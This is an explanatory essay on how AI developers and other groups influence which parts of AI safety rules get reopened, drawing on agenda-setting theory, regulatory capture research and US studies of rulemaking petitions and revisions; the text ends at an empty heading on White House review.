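# Who sets the agenda for revising AI safety rules

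## What does it mean to set the agenda for revising a safety rule?

An AI safety rule is a binding duty meant to prevent harm from AI systems, such as a duty to test a model, report incidents, publish a safety framework or keep a system out of certain uses. Governments have begun to reopen these rules soon after making them, and the European Union did so before its main law fully applied. Setting the agenda for a revision means choosing which parts of the rules an authority will reconsider, as distinct from deciding whether and how to change them. The companies that build general-purpose AI models ("developers") have an interest in that choice, as do the workers and members of the public the rules are meant to protect.

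Researchers have studied agenda-setting for much longer in other fields, such as environmental law. In late 2008, a huge spill of coal ash, the toxic waste of coal-fired power stations, hit Kingston, Tennessee. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to prevent such spills in 2015. In May 2017, after a change of president, a consortium of electric utilities and industry associations filed a rulemaking petition (a formal request that a US agency issue, amend or repeal a rule) asking the EPA to revisit parts of the coal ash rule. The agency agreed within four months, and in July 2018 it signed a softer version that would reportedly save the industry $28–31 million a year. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters, 2019) contrasts this with an earlier petition that asked the EPA to limit carbon dioxide from cars, a well-known gap in the rules. The agency refused, and the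 question stayed closed until the Supreme Court held in 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that the refusal was arbitrary.

The same procedure got one question considered in four months, but it took a Supreme Court case to get climate change considered. The size of the harm can't explain the difference, since climate change was at least as large a problem.

### Keeping a question off the agenda

In the early 1960s, many political scientists measured power by listing a town's contested issues and seeing who won most often. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that this method misses people whose power lies in preventing a contest. They called the practice "nondecision-making", which they defined as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A plainer name for keeping a question from coming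 up at all is agenda blocking.

Their example comes from a study of a small American town, given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it made decisions by unanimous vote, and that people outside the professions held most of the leading posts. Nobody voted them down, so a researcher who counted votes would have found no conflict over the schools.

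Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from a decision not to act, and the carbon dioxide case shows why the distinction matters. In that case, somebody asked the agency to act and it refused, so a court could examine the refusal. The Springdale administrators left no refusal for a court to examine.

Bachrach and Baratz conceded that nobody can observe a non-event, but argued that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider for the values and rules of the game that favour some groups over others. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises the idea for failing to distinguish covert control by particular people from a general bias in the system. That criticism seems right, and it applies directly to AI. A topic's absence from a list of questions is evidence of a lobbyist's influence if the lobbyist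 got it struck, but not if an overworked official never thought of it. A claim of agenda blocking therefore needs some evidence that the question existed, such as a comment, a petition or a deleted clause in a draft, and some evidence of who kept it off the agenda.

A record of success can also overstate a group's influence. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist Carl Friedrich to explain why. A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will see all of them pass, but this doesn't show power over Congress. Similarly, a trade association that asks only for what the agency already wants to do will always get what it asks for, but may have no influence.

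### How a question gets onto the agenda

The most popular account of how a question does reach officials comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise it as three streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop ideas and solutions. The politics stream consists of current political conditions, such as elections and the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and the three streams can join. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who put time, energy and money into getting a change, help join them by linking the solution they favour to a problem that already worries officials.

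The coal ash petition fits the scheme well. The utilities presented the cost and rigidity of the 2015 rule as the problem, their petition contained a proposal, and the election had made the politics favourable. The utilities had a written request ready within months of the new administration taking office. Because windows close, it helps to have the text drafted beforehand, and an organisation with permanent regulatory staff is better placed to do that than one that forms in response to events.

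Signé's (2026) review of this literature, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes later work by Herweg and colleagues that splits Kingdon's policy window in two. A problem and a proposal come together in the "agenda window", and the proposal has to survive vetoes and win enough party votes in the "decision window". An industry might dominate one window and lose in the other, so its influence over which questions are considered and its influence over what is decided need separate evidence.

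People who design the process can also shape the agenda without arguing about substance. Signé reports three tactics that Johannesson and Qvist (2020) identified: controlling who participates, narrowing attention so that contested parts get little scrutiny, and moving in small steps so that decision-makers commit to each piece before they can see the full change. Another tactic is "venue shopping", moving an issue to a forum that is likely to be more sympathetic. In the United States, that can mean pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter.

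DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied Kingdon's scheme, and they quote an earlier review's complaint that scholars share its vocabulary without sharing definitions. The scheme can fit almost any outcome after the fact, so it is probably best to treat it as a list of places to look.

It also has trouble explaining why so many policies go unchanged for years, which Baumgartner and Jones do explain. In their account of American politics, most issues are routine most of the time, but dramatic changes also occur regularly, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* stresses that the same institutions produce both the stability and the sudden changes. Stability comes from a "policy monopoly", in which a settled group controls both how people understand an issue and who has access to the officials deciding it. Sudden change comes when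 outsiders get into a forum where they can redefine the issue. AI rules are too new to have had a long stable period, so for them the theory is more of a warning that the groups that become the usual participants now may be hard to dislodge later.

A focusing event (a sudden, visible event such as an accident) can break a monopoly, but it doesn't do so automatically. According to Signé, Thomas Birkland found that the effect depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. The EPA finished its rule more than six years after the Kingston spill.

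Signé reviews two recent studies that apply these ideas to AI. Khanal and colleagues (2025) argue that large technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote problems, offer themselves as the solution and fund the politics. If so, they don't need to wait for Kingdon's streams to meet by luck. Schiff (2024) found that public attention to AI on social media shapes what Congress attends to, both in general and on AI's economic side. Public discussion of AI's ethics had no such effect, even though policymakers' own interest in ethics was growing. Schiff's study measures attention rather than changes to rules, so it can't show who gets a rule revised, but it suggests that even a loud public may not determine which aspect of a problem officials take up.

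### Why a few firms organise more easily than many people

Someone has to ask for a rule to be revised, and the economist Mancur Olson explained why some groups rarely manage to ask. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a shared interest won't necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. The common assumption had been that they would, much as one person acts on a private interest.

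Suppose a change to a rule is worth *V* in total to a group of *n* members who benefit equally, and a campaign for it costs *C*. A member who pays for the campaign alone gains *V/n*, so paying makes sense only if *V/n* is greater than *C*. In an invented example, two firms stand to gain $100 million between them from a looser rule, and a campaign costs $1 million. Each firm would gain $50 million, so either would pay for the whole campaign by itself. A million people stand to lose the same $100 million, or $100 each, and none of them will spend $1 million to save $100. Asking each for a $5 subscription doesn't solve the problem, because people benefit whether or not they subscribe, and one subscription will almost never decide the outcome. Only the firms are likely to campaign, even though both sides have the same total at stake.

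When the members of a group differ in size, the largest tends to pay for what benefits them all, and the rest free-ride. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. So in an industry with a few giant companies, the giants are likely to do most of the lobbying, and presumably they also decide what the industry asks for.

Large groups can escape the trap if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that each person receives depending on whether they contribute. In the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), Olson's clearest example is labour unions, which may be able to make membership a condition of employment and can picket a workplace. The unemployed can do neither. Olson adds that highly trained professionals usually organise before skilled workers, and skilled workers before the less skilled. For AI, this implies that "affected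 workers" is too broad a category. Unionised staff whose employer brings in an AI system have an organisation to speak for them, while people who have already lost their jobs to one probably don't.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, builds on Olson's argument to describe a race between what policymakers learn and how powerful an industry becomes. Policymakers learn what harm a new technology does mostly by watching people use it, but wide use also makes the industry rich and politically strong. By the time officials know which rule they want, they may no longer be able to pass it. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle. The chapter offers an argument but no data on AI lobbying, and its own account of interest groups leaves room for doubt. Callander says their strength depends on money, the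 number of votes they can deliver, where those votes are, and how sympathetic the public finds their message, so a rich industry that voters dislike could do badly.

Olson's theory predicts who organises, but not who wins. Olson also wrote that it was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic organisations. Much of the campaigning for stricter AI rules comes from groups that rely on donations, so the theory does little to explain why these groups exist, and their existence doesn't refute it.

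### When industry influence amounts to capture

When a well-organised industry gets what it wants, people tend to call it "regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss (2014) try to make the phrase precise in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

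Regulatory capture can work in opposite directions. Older work, especially by the economist George Stigler, focused on rules that keep competitors out of a market so that established firms can charge more. Carpenter and Moss contrast this entry-barrier capture with "corrosive capture", in which firms get a rule's wording or enforcement made weaker than lawmakers intended or the public interest requires. They think most plausible cases in recent decades are corrosive, and they list pre-emption as one of the tools. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

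A developer could in principle want either kind of capture. It might lobby to delay a testing requirement, or back a licence that a start-up can't afford. Callander expects early entrants to press for technical standards that favour their own approach, which would be the entry-barrier kind. So a developer may be seeking capture even when it calls for stricter rules.

A rule that suits the industry does not prove capture. Stigler advised inferring a policy's purpose from who gained by it. But the economist Roger Noll, quoted by Carpenter and Moss, pointed out that every regulation redistributes money, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss discuss the example of US limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers.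 He may have been right, but a rule can also stay in place out of inertia, because the American system makes any change difficult, or because the public likes it. A rule may also favour firms because an official made a mistake, or as a side effect of serving the public well. For example, dropping a duplicate reporting form would please every developer and might harm nobody.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three kinds of evidence. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest required, in terms an opponent could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They should also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. This standard is very high. The closest American candidate they can name is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct airline regulator, and even there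 they find proof of industry action elusive. They accept that their standard may miss real cases, but prefer that to seeing capture everywhere. Complaints about that tendency are old. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter quote a 1974 remark by Richard Posner on the lack of systematic research.

Carpenter and Moss also say that capture comes in degrees, and that a rule under what they call weak capture still does more good than having no rule. They think deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture than the same change by an agency, because voters have had some say in it. Legislatures made several of the AI revisions, including those most often blamed on capture, so capture is harder to prove in those cases.

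In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts how the industry influences American AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, more than any other channel, including direct lobbying. Their definition is similar to the one above but broader, since it includes framing a problem in the industry's favour. The interviews record 17 people's impressions and don't measure influence, but they are a reason to look at the agenda closely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues also caution that some industry participation is desirable, since the companies know things about their systems that regulators don't.

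### Who can reopen a rule

In a retrospective review, an authority re-examines a rule already in force to decide whether to keep, change or repeal it. The ways of starting a review differ a good deal in who can use them.

| Route | Who can start it | What the authority then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause: a provision that requires re-examination of a law, or part of it, by a set date | The legislators who wrote the clause; afterwards the calendar does the work | Carry out the review, though usually without any duty to change the rule |
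| Rulemaking petition (US) | Any "interested person", including a company, a union or an individual | Answer within a reasonable time; it may refuse |
| Government call for input, such as a US request for information, which invites written comments before any rule is proposed | The government | Usually nothing beyond collecting the replies |
| Legislative amendment | In the US, members of Congress or of a state legislature; in the EU, normally only the European Commission can propose one | Debate and vote, if the proposal gets that far |
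| Court order | Anyone with the legal standing to sue | Obey the ruling, for example by reconsidering a refusal or redoing part of a rule |
| Accident or other focusing event | Nobody by design, though organised groups can make use of it | Nothing, unless a law says otherwise |

In principle, the petition is the most democratic of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2020) explains that an agency must consider a petition and, if it refuses, generally give a brief reason. If the agency grants the petition, it still has to follow the normal rulemaking procedure, which often means publishing a proposal and taking comments, and it can't go beyond the powers Congress gave it. A 2014 review by a federal advisory body found that few agencies had official procedures for handling petitions, and that treatment varied even within a single agency. This uncertainty favours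 people who petition often. Still, Walters, who tracked petitions to three agencies over some sixteen years, found little evidence of outright capture through them.

Courts give the petition some force. Since *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a petitioner who can afford a lawsuit can sue an agency that ignores the petition or arbitrarily refuses it.

Anyone may reply to a government's call for input, but the government has already chosen the question. If officials ask which rules hold back innovation, a union can write in about a missing protection, but they can fairly reply that they didn't ask about that. Legislative proposals work similarly. The European Commission decided what went into the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the EU's AI Act in 2026, before anyone else could vote on it. In both cases, the decisive influence may come before the first public document, when the process is least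 visible.

### Four tests for the AI cases

These ideas reduce to four questions about each revision of an AI rule. Who first asked for the change? What did the authority reopen, and what did it leave alone? Whose wishes does the result match? What would probably have happened without the pressure?

The last of these is the hardest, and the one people most often skip. *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses the philosopher Brian Barry's definition of power as the ability to change outcomes, in the direction one wants, from what they would otherwise have been. Whether people get what they want depends on their power, but also on their luck, meaning whether they would have got it without acting.

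The coal ash rule shows how the answers can differ. The utilities asked first, in a petition that is on record. The EPA reopened the parts of the rule that bothered them, and the result was close to what they had long wanted, while environmental groups called it a betrayal. Walters also notes that the softer rule was part of a much wider deregulatory drive at the EPA under the new administration, and that the first phase of the revision was to concentrate on provisions already remanded to the agency. Some revision was therefore coming whether or not the utilities filed a petition. The remand doesn't explain why the rule became looser, since it didn't require that. Both the utilities' lobbying and the administration's own convictions favored a looser rule, and the public record doesn't separate their effects.

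It will often be hard to tell who set the agenda for revising an AI safety rule. A developer may have asked for a change that an authority already favoured, and the first public request may follow months of private meetings. The most useful evidence is usually what the authority planned before the request arrived, or how a comparable authority handled the same question under less pressure.

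## Who gets existing rules reopened in fields that have been studied for longer?

The coal ash petition succeeded within four months, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often an industry gets an agency to reconsider a rule. Two studies of US agencies offer counts, but each leaves some requests out. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) started from finished rules and traced every later revision, so it covers the changes that were made but not the requests that failed. Walters started from petitions and followed each one to the agency's reply, which captures failed petitions but misses requests made by letter or phone.

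### Agencies revise most of their rules, often quietly

Wagner and colleagues studied four sets of rules dating from the mid-1970s onwards. Two sets came from the EPA, one requiring manufacturers to test particular chemicals for toxicity and the other limiting toxic air pollutants. The other two were workplace rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and rules for television and low-power radio stations from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The researchers counted as a revision any final rule that changed, added to or withdrew part of an earlier "parent" rule.

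The agencies had revised 73% of the 183 parent rules at least once, for a total of 462 revisions. The EPA had revised close to 90% of its parent rules. OSHA and the FCC had each revised a little over half of theirs, though many of the parent rules at those two agencies were themselves revisions of older rules. Revision often began before a rule had taken effect.

Many of these changes were trivial. One OSHA revision corrected "of" to "or" in the heading of a table. But another revision, labeled a technical correction, changed "should" to "shall" in the safety requirements for certain concrete operations, which apparently turned advice into a legal duty. An agency's label is therefore a poor guide to how much a revision matters.

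Agencies normally have to publish a proposal and take comments on it, whether they are making a new rule or revising an old one. They can skip this procedure, known as notice and comment, for "good cause", for instance when a change is too minor to interest the public. Only a third of the revisions went through notice and comment. For another quarter, the agency gave outsiders some other chance to respond, sometimes after it had already published the change. Earlier studies of federal rules in general found that roughly half or more went through notice and comment. But Wagner and colleagues didn't compare how agencies made each revision with how they had made the original rule, and small corrections need less consultation anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show that agencies consulted too little on revisions.

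The EPA's changes to its chemical-testing rules are harder to excuse. The agency negotiated them privately with the manufacturers and published them later in annual batches, in some cases a year or more after they had taken effect. An environmental group that wanted to object would first have had to find out about them. The EPA often printed only the new wording, without the old wording or a reason for the change. It changed the test rule for a group of chemicals called fluoroalkenes five times in six years without inviting comments. Each change looked minor, but together they appear to have been significant, and the pressure for them came entirely from industry.

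The FCC, by contrast, had comments or other outside input on record for 63% of its revisions, and when petitions prompted a change, they often came from several groups that disagreed with one another. Wagner and colleagues suggest this is because the FCC works among well-organised rival groups that watch what it does. Manufacturers faced no well-organised opponent when they negotiated over chemical tests.

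### What prompts a revision

The researchers' coders recorded the reason for each revision given in its preamble, the explanation an agency publishes with a rule. Their ranking of these triggers covers three sets of rules and leaves out the air pollution limits. The most common trigger was the agency itself, followed by informal pressure from interest groups and then formal petitions. Court orders and acts of Congress were less common. Informal pressure was especially prominent in the chemical-testing rules, where regulated companies apparently asked for about two-thirds of the changes.

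The agency's first place in this ranking is open to some doubt. Officials have little reason to mention a lobbyist's phone call or a hint from the White House in a published preamble, so the cases credited to the agency probably include many in which somebody outside had the idea. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a large grey area between the agency's own initiative and outside pressure. Walters summarises a study in which William West and Connor Raso traced a sample of finished rules to their origins. About half had emerged from informal dealings between officials and businesses within existing programmes, and a statute or a court had compelled the rest.

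Elections mattered less at OSHA than the coal ash case might suggest. The number of revisions that went through notice and comment didn't visibly rise in the two years after a new president took office. A jump in 1986 probably had more to do with a new agency head who cared about toxic exposures. But OSHA finished only a handful of such revisions in any year, so an effect of elections would have been hard to see, and the count doesn't show whether the rules became stricter or looser.

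Courts prompted fewer revisions than most other sources, but they contributed to some of the more important ones. A court helped bring about at least one revision to four of the six OSHA and FCC rules that the researchers studied in depth. Labour groups had gone to court over two of the three OSHA rules.

OSHA's rule on formaldehyde, a carcinogen, shows how differently industry and organised labour can get a rule changed. Between December 1988 and August 1991, the agency seven times suspended the parts about informing workers of the hazard. One suspension was to give a court time to consider a motion from the Formaldehyde Institute, an industry body. Organised labour, meanwhile, had to sue to get a safety question reopened. A federal appeals court found that OSHA hadn't adequately explained why exposures below one part per million posed an insignificant risk, and sent the rule back for more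 analysis.

Evidence on whether the 462 revisions strengthened or weakened the rules is limited. In a pilot exercise, Wagner and colleagues coded the individual changes within each revision. Most of OSHA's changes appeared to weaken a rule or extend a deadline, as did an even larger share of the changes to the EPA's chemical-testing rules. Most of the FCC's changes neither strengthened nor weakened a rule, and the rest were split fairly evenly between the two. The researchers had not yet run quality checks on this coding. They point out that a weaker rule may be the right response to new information, so even a reliable count of weakened rules wouldn't show that industry had got something it shouldn't have.

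### Who petitions, and who succeeds

Walters collected all 290 petitions that three agencies received from 2000 through most of 2016. The agencies were the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (which regulates meat and poultry) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Businesses filed 170 of them, individually or through industry associations.

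He read each petition, or the agency's description of it, and coded four things:

- who sent it: an individual, a public interest group, a single business or an industry association
- whether it asked for more regulation or less
- whether the change was substantive, meaning that it would alter policy, or merely technical
- whether it asked for a new rule or for an amendment to an existing one

A typical business petition came from the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers in 2007. NHTSA required carmakers to test airbags with child seats from an official list, but the agency had let the list go out of date and nobody made those seats any more. The carmakers asked for more flexibility about which edition of the list they could use. Individuals tended to ask for new requirements. Justine May wrote to NHTSA in January 2000 because the tyres on her recreational vehicle kept blowing out. The vehicle's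 appliances and fittings had put it over its maximum load, and the manufacturer told her that no regulation obliged it to report how much the vehicle could carry. She asked NHTSA to create one, and the agency agreed and published the final rule in December 2007.

A research assistant recoded a random sample as a check. The two coders agreed on the type of petitioner 87.5% of the time and on the direction of the request 82.5% of the time. After allowing for chance, agreement on direction was only moderate, so figures for "more" or "less" regulation are approximate.

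The agencies answered 175 of the 290 petitions and granted 63. By the end of the study, 40 had led to a final rule. The table shows how each type of petitioner fared. The last column, calculated from the others, counts an unanswered petition as a failure.

| Petitioner | Petitions filed | Share answered | Share granted, of those answered | Share granted, of all filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 41 | 73% | 20% | 15% |
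| Public interest groups | 78 | 45% | 34% | 15% |
| Single businesses | 98 | 69% | 34% | 23% |
| Industry associations | 72 | 58% | 52% | 31% |

Agencies granted 41% of the petitions they answered from business and 28% of those from everyone else. Counting unanswered petitions lowers these rates to about 26% and 15%, a wider gap in relative terms. Including them seems right because an agency can keep a question closed by never replying, and more than half of the petitions from public interest groups got no reply. Some of those were probably recent petitions that the agency hadn't reached when the study ended.

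Petitioners waited a median of 573 days for an answer, and the longest wait was over ten years. Single businesses heard back fastest. Individuals were the most likely to get an answer, but they waited longest for it. Companies on the Fortune 500 list or its global equivalent got answers at about twice the rate of smaller firms. The one clear advantage for public interest groups was that their successful petitions got through faster than anyone else's, though there were only about a dozen.

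Experience also helped. A single business that had filed at least one other petition had a 44% chance of success once the agency answered, compared with 27% for a newcomer. David Nixon found a similar pattern at the FCC, where about half of all rulemakings begin with a successful petition. Walters quotes his finding that "institutionalized players clearly enjoy advantages" in getting the commission to accept their proposals. Nixon didn't follow the petitions beyond that point or judge how much they mattered, so his research shows who gets access to the agenda but little about the resulting rules.

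### Were the agencies even-handed?

Walters concludes that the agencies were more or less even-handed. They could have pleased industry at little risk, since hardly anybody monitors petitions, yet they turned down or ignored most of what industry asked for. When single firms got an answer, their requests for stricter rules succeeded 26% of the time and their requests for softer ones 42%, the opposite of what one would expect if companies had been using petitions to burden their competitors. The kind of request also seemed to matter more than who sent it. With the type of petitioner held constant, asking for less regulation raised the chance of success by about 17 percentage points, while asking for a substantive change lowered it by 20. In Walters's account, agencies are pragmatic and like small repairs to existing rules, whoever suggests them.

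Walters also applies a test for regulatory capture from the political scientist Susan Yackee. The test has three conditions: first, one group dominates the lobbying; second, that group is consistently more influential than the rest; and third, the agency favors it even against the evidence. He thinks the petitions fail the second condition, and arguably the first. When he separates single businesses (34% of petitions) from industry associations (25%), no group dominates, and public interest groups are not far behind at 27%.

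That argument is weaker than the others. Walters has a good reason to separate single businesses from associations, because businesses compete and an association has to speak for all of them. But he also combines individuals with public interest groups because they usually want similar things, and observes that together they filed more petitions than either kind of business. By the same reasoning, single businesses and associations should be grouped when asking who wants rules softened, because 56% of the petitions from single businesses and 58% of those from associations asked for that. Treated as one group, business filed most of the petitions and won more often, by a statistically significant margin.

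So the study is good evidence against capture. "Even-handed" goes somewhat further than the figures allow.

### Equal treatment of unequal requests

Even if an agency ignored who was asking, business would prompt most of the amendments if it filed most of the requests. In Walters's data, business filed 141 of the 197 petitions to amend an existing rule, or 72%, compared with 59% of petitions overall. If the agency granted 30% of the requests from each side, about 42 from business and 17 from everyone else would succeed, and business would have prompted 72% of the resulting amendments. Business filed an even larger share of the petitions to soften regulation, 97 of 115, or 84%. At the same 30% rate, about 29 of these from business and 5 from everyone else would succeed.

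The 30% is an assumption, and the true rates favoured business, so the actual results were more lopsided than in this example. But the example shows that treating each request fairly can't correct an imbalance in who makes them. An agency could be impartial by any reasonable test and still spend most of its time on the regulated industry's complaints.

Part of the reason is that people who already have to comply with a rule know which clause is out of date, so reopening it is a more natural request for them. People harmed by a gap in the rules often have no clause to amend, so they ask for a new rule. Of the petitions from outside business, 53% sought a new rule, compared with 17% of those from business. A process that considers only existing rules will therefore tend to attract industry, even if nobody designed it to.

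Of the 290 petitions, 60% sought more regulation, including 73 from business. The National Chicken Council wanted labels on raw stuffed chicken that customers might mistake for cooked, and General Motors wanted daytime running lamps to be compulsory. If the agencies had granted 30% of each kind of request, they would have accepted about 52 for more regulation and 35 for less. The balance shifted towards deregulation because the agencies preferred narrow, technical changes that eased a burden. When individuals or public interest groups asked for a substantive change that would add regulation, they succeeded only about 16% of the time.

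Business doesn't dominate petitions in every field. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz found 38 petitions to the EPA from 1999 to 2011. Industry filed only five, and none of those five sought less regulation. Walters doubts that the sample is representative, because the EPA keeps no complete record of its petitions and may never have published some of them. If the sample is even roughly representative, the mix of petitioners in a field with strong campaigning organisations can be very different from the mix in car safety or meat inspection.

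### Reviews that don't wait for a complaint

Petitions and letters depend on somebody asking, but a formal retrospective review, ordered by a president or a statute, could in principle find problems that nobody powerful has complained about. Aldy (2014), in *Learning from Experience*, traces these reviews in the United States to a 1978 order from President Carter, and every administration from then until his report carried out some version.

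In practice, reviewers have mostly looked for burdens. Carter's order told agencies to consider whether a rule was still needed, how many complaints it had attracted, what burdens it imposed and whether it overlapped with other rules. As Aldy notes, the order set no standard for comparing costs with benefits. A reviewer who considered only costs might want to cut a rule that costs $100 million but brings benefits of $10 billion. Because the list included complaints, reviewers would pay most attention to people who complained, even when no complaint was needed to start the review. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to find and remove "any unnecessary regulatory burden", and stopped most new rules in the meantime. Some agencies said afterwards that this was too little time to do the job properly.

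The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 created a permanent duty for agencies to review, within ten years of issuing them, rules that significantly affect many small businesses or other small organisations. Aldy calls the Act's effect mixed at best. The EPA and OSHA, for example, reviewed only the rules they had predicted would have a large effect on small organisations. They left out rules whose effect turned out larger than expected, which are presumably the ones a review should catch.

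This helps to explain why, in the other study, Wagner and colleagues found that more than 99% of revisions came from agencies' ordinary business rather than from formal reviews, even though such reviews had been compulsory in one form or another for most of the period. They reason that agencies would have mentioned any such review to earn credit with the White House.

The Obama administration's reviews did more. Agencies planned over 650 reviews, finished more than a third within two years of publishing their final plans, and changed the rules in over 90% of those. Aldy reports tens of billions of dollars in savings. His main examples are simpler reporting for hospitals ($5 billion over five years), chemical hazard labels that match the international standard ($2.5 billion) and the removal of duplicate requirements for dairies ($650 million). All three lowered costs for regulated organisations.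 The changes may have been sensible, but the organisations also had every reason to raise these problems themselves. Aldy concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without the president's orders. He also found that at most about 10% of the most economically important rules issued around that time came out of a retrospective review, and none included a plan for a future one.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reviews aimed at easing burdens may be redundant, since industry already gets agencies to look at those problems. They see a better case for reviewing rules whose beneficiaries are too scattered to press for changes, especially when new evidence suggests that a rule should be stricter. Christopher Walker, who reviewed their study for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, concludes more generally that if interest groups distort the everyday process, agencies need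 formal reviews all the more. Walker is right that the everyday process can't be relied on to correct itself. But the record since 1978 suggests that agencies conducting formal reviews will respond to the same complaints unless someone tells them to look for other problems, and they rarely have spare staff for that.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

These studies are about established agencies amending their own rules. Most AI safety rules are new statutes, and that changes who can reopen them. NHTSA could grant a carmaker's petition about child seats because the rule was its own, but no agency can rewrite a statute because a developer asks. A legislature, in turn, can't use the "good cause" exception to make a change without a vote. Small changes are therefore more likely to accumulate quietly, as they did in the fluoroalkenes rule, in the technical standards and guidance beneath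 an AI law than in the law itself.

The agencies' resistance to pressure may not carry over to AI either. Walters attributes it largely to their commitment to existing programmes, which they understood well and wanted to keep working. A new office supervising AI has had less time to develop that knowledge or commitment. His data also end in 2016, before the first Trump administration ordered agencies to find two rules to cut for each new one. Most of the petitions he studied concerned matters that few people follow, but AI attracts far more attention, which could make it harder for an industry to get its way unnoticed.

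Other findings from these fields probably do apply to AI. Agencies often revised rules before the rules took effect, so the EU's decision to reopen its AI Act before the act fully applied looks less odd. Postponing a deadline was a common way to change a rule without rewriting its substance. AI developers, like carmakers, have to comply with the existing text and will know its faults in detail, so they will probably make most of the requests to amend it even if officials treat everyone alike.

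The largest uncertainty is which of the older fields AI resembles. If campaign groups, unions and rival companies follow the revisions closely, the process may look like the FCC's, with competing demands on the record. The chemical-testing rules are a more worrying precedent, because usually only the manufacturers asked for changes.

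## Once a rule is under review, how much does business pressure change it?

Once a US agency starts to amend a rule, outsiders can press for changes while officials draft the proposal, during public comment, during White House review of important rules, and after the final text appears. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of this pressure at each stage, but few separated amendments from new rules, so their results apply to rulemaking in general.

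### Before the agency publishes a proposal

Many federal departments restrict private conversations about a proposal once it is public, or require officials to summarize them in the rule's file. These limits usually don't apply while officials are still drafting. Drafting is also a good time to make requests, because the proposal limits what anyone can obtain later. Courts are critical of final rules that stray too far from it.

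Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, measured how much these off-the-record contacts matter, using 19 rules from seven transport-related agencies. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency describes what it might do and asks for comments before it drafts a proposal. Yackee's team telephoned people who had commented on these notices, and 133 agreed to take part. Coders judged whether each person had wanted more regulation than the notice suggested, less, or about the same, and whether the agency had moved in that direction by the time it published a proposal or withdrew the rule.

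Of the 126 people who answered the question, 49 had been in touch with officials outside their written comment, mostly face to face. They had an estimated 82% chance of seeing the rule shift toward what they wanted, compared with 58% for everyone else. The gap remained when Yackee accounted for other tactics, such as working through Congress or the courts. People with private contacts were also more likely to have given the agency data or suggested wording, which may partly explain why they did better.

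Yackee then separated agenda building, which here means shaping a proposal, from agenda blocking, which means getting the agency to drop a rule. For the 12 rules that agencies finished, private contact was associated with a rise in the chance of success from 64% to 82%. For the seven they withdrew, the rise was from 43% to 84%. The result for withdrawn rules is based on only 41 people, and Yackee calls both results suggestive. They are too uncertain to show that private contact works better for blocking than for building. All seven withdrawn rules had already reached public notice, so this blocking happened at a later stage than in Springdale, where the question never came up.

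Business made 31% of the private contacts. Government bodies, mainly state transport departments, made 39% and thought their contacts had the most effect, while business rated its own influence lowest. Four of the 20 contacts on withdrawn rules came from business. The survey may have missed some professional lobbyists, since people based around Washington were less likely to take part. But on these figures, the study is evidence that private access works, but not that it works especially well for companies.

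### During public comment

Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied ten low-profile rules from each of four agencies. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, report that business sent more than 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, summarize the study as finding that business comments affected the content of the final rules and other comments did not.

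Two earlier studies found little sign that taking part gave industry disproportionate influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites both, one by Marissa Golden from 1998 and one by David Nixon and colleagues from 2002 on comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Tran and colleagues read later studies, which had more data, as showing that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, do have more influence on final rules. The Yackees' result is probably the better guide to obscure rules, since they sampled those. It is less clear that it holds for rules in the news.

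Agencies' responses also depend on what a comment asks for. *When Will They Listen?* reports that, on rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often. Walters found a similar preference for small fixes in agencies' replies to petitions. In both cases, this preference probably favours the companies that know a rule's wording best.

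### During White House review

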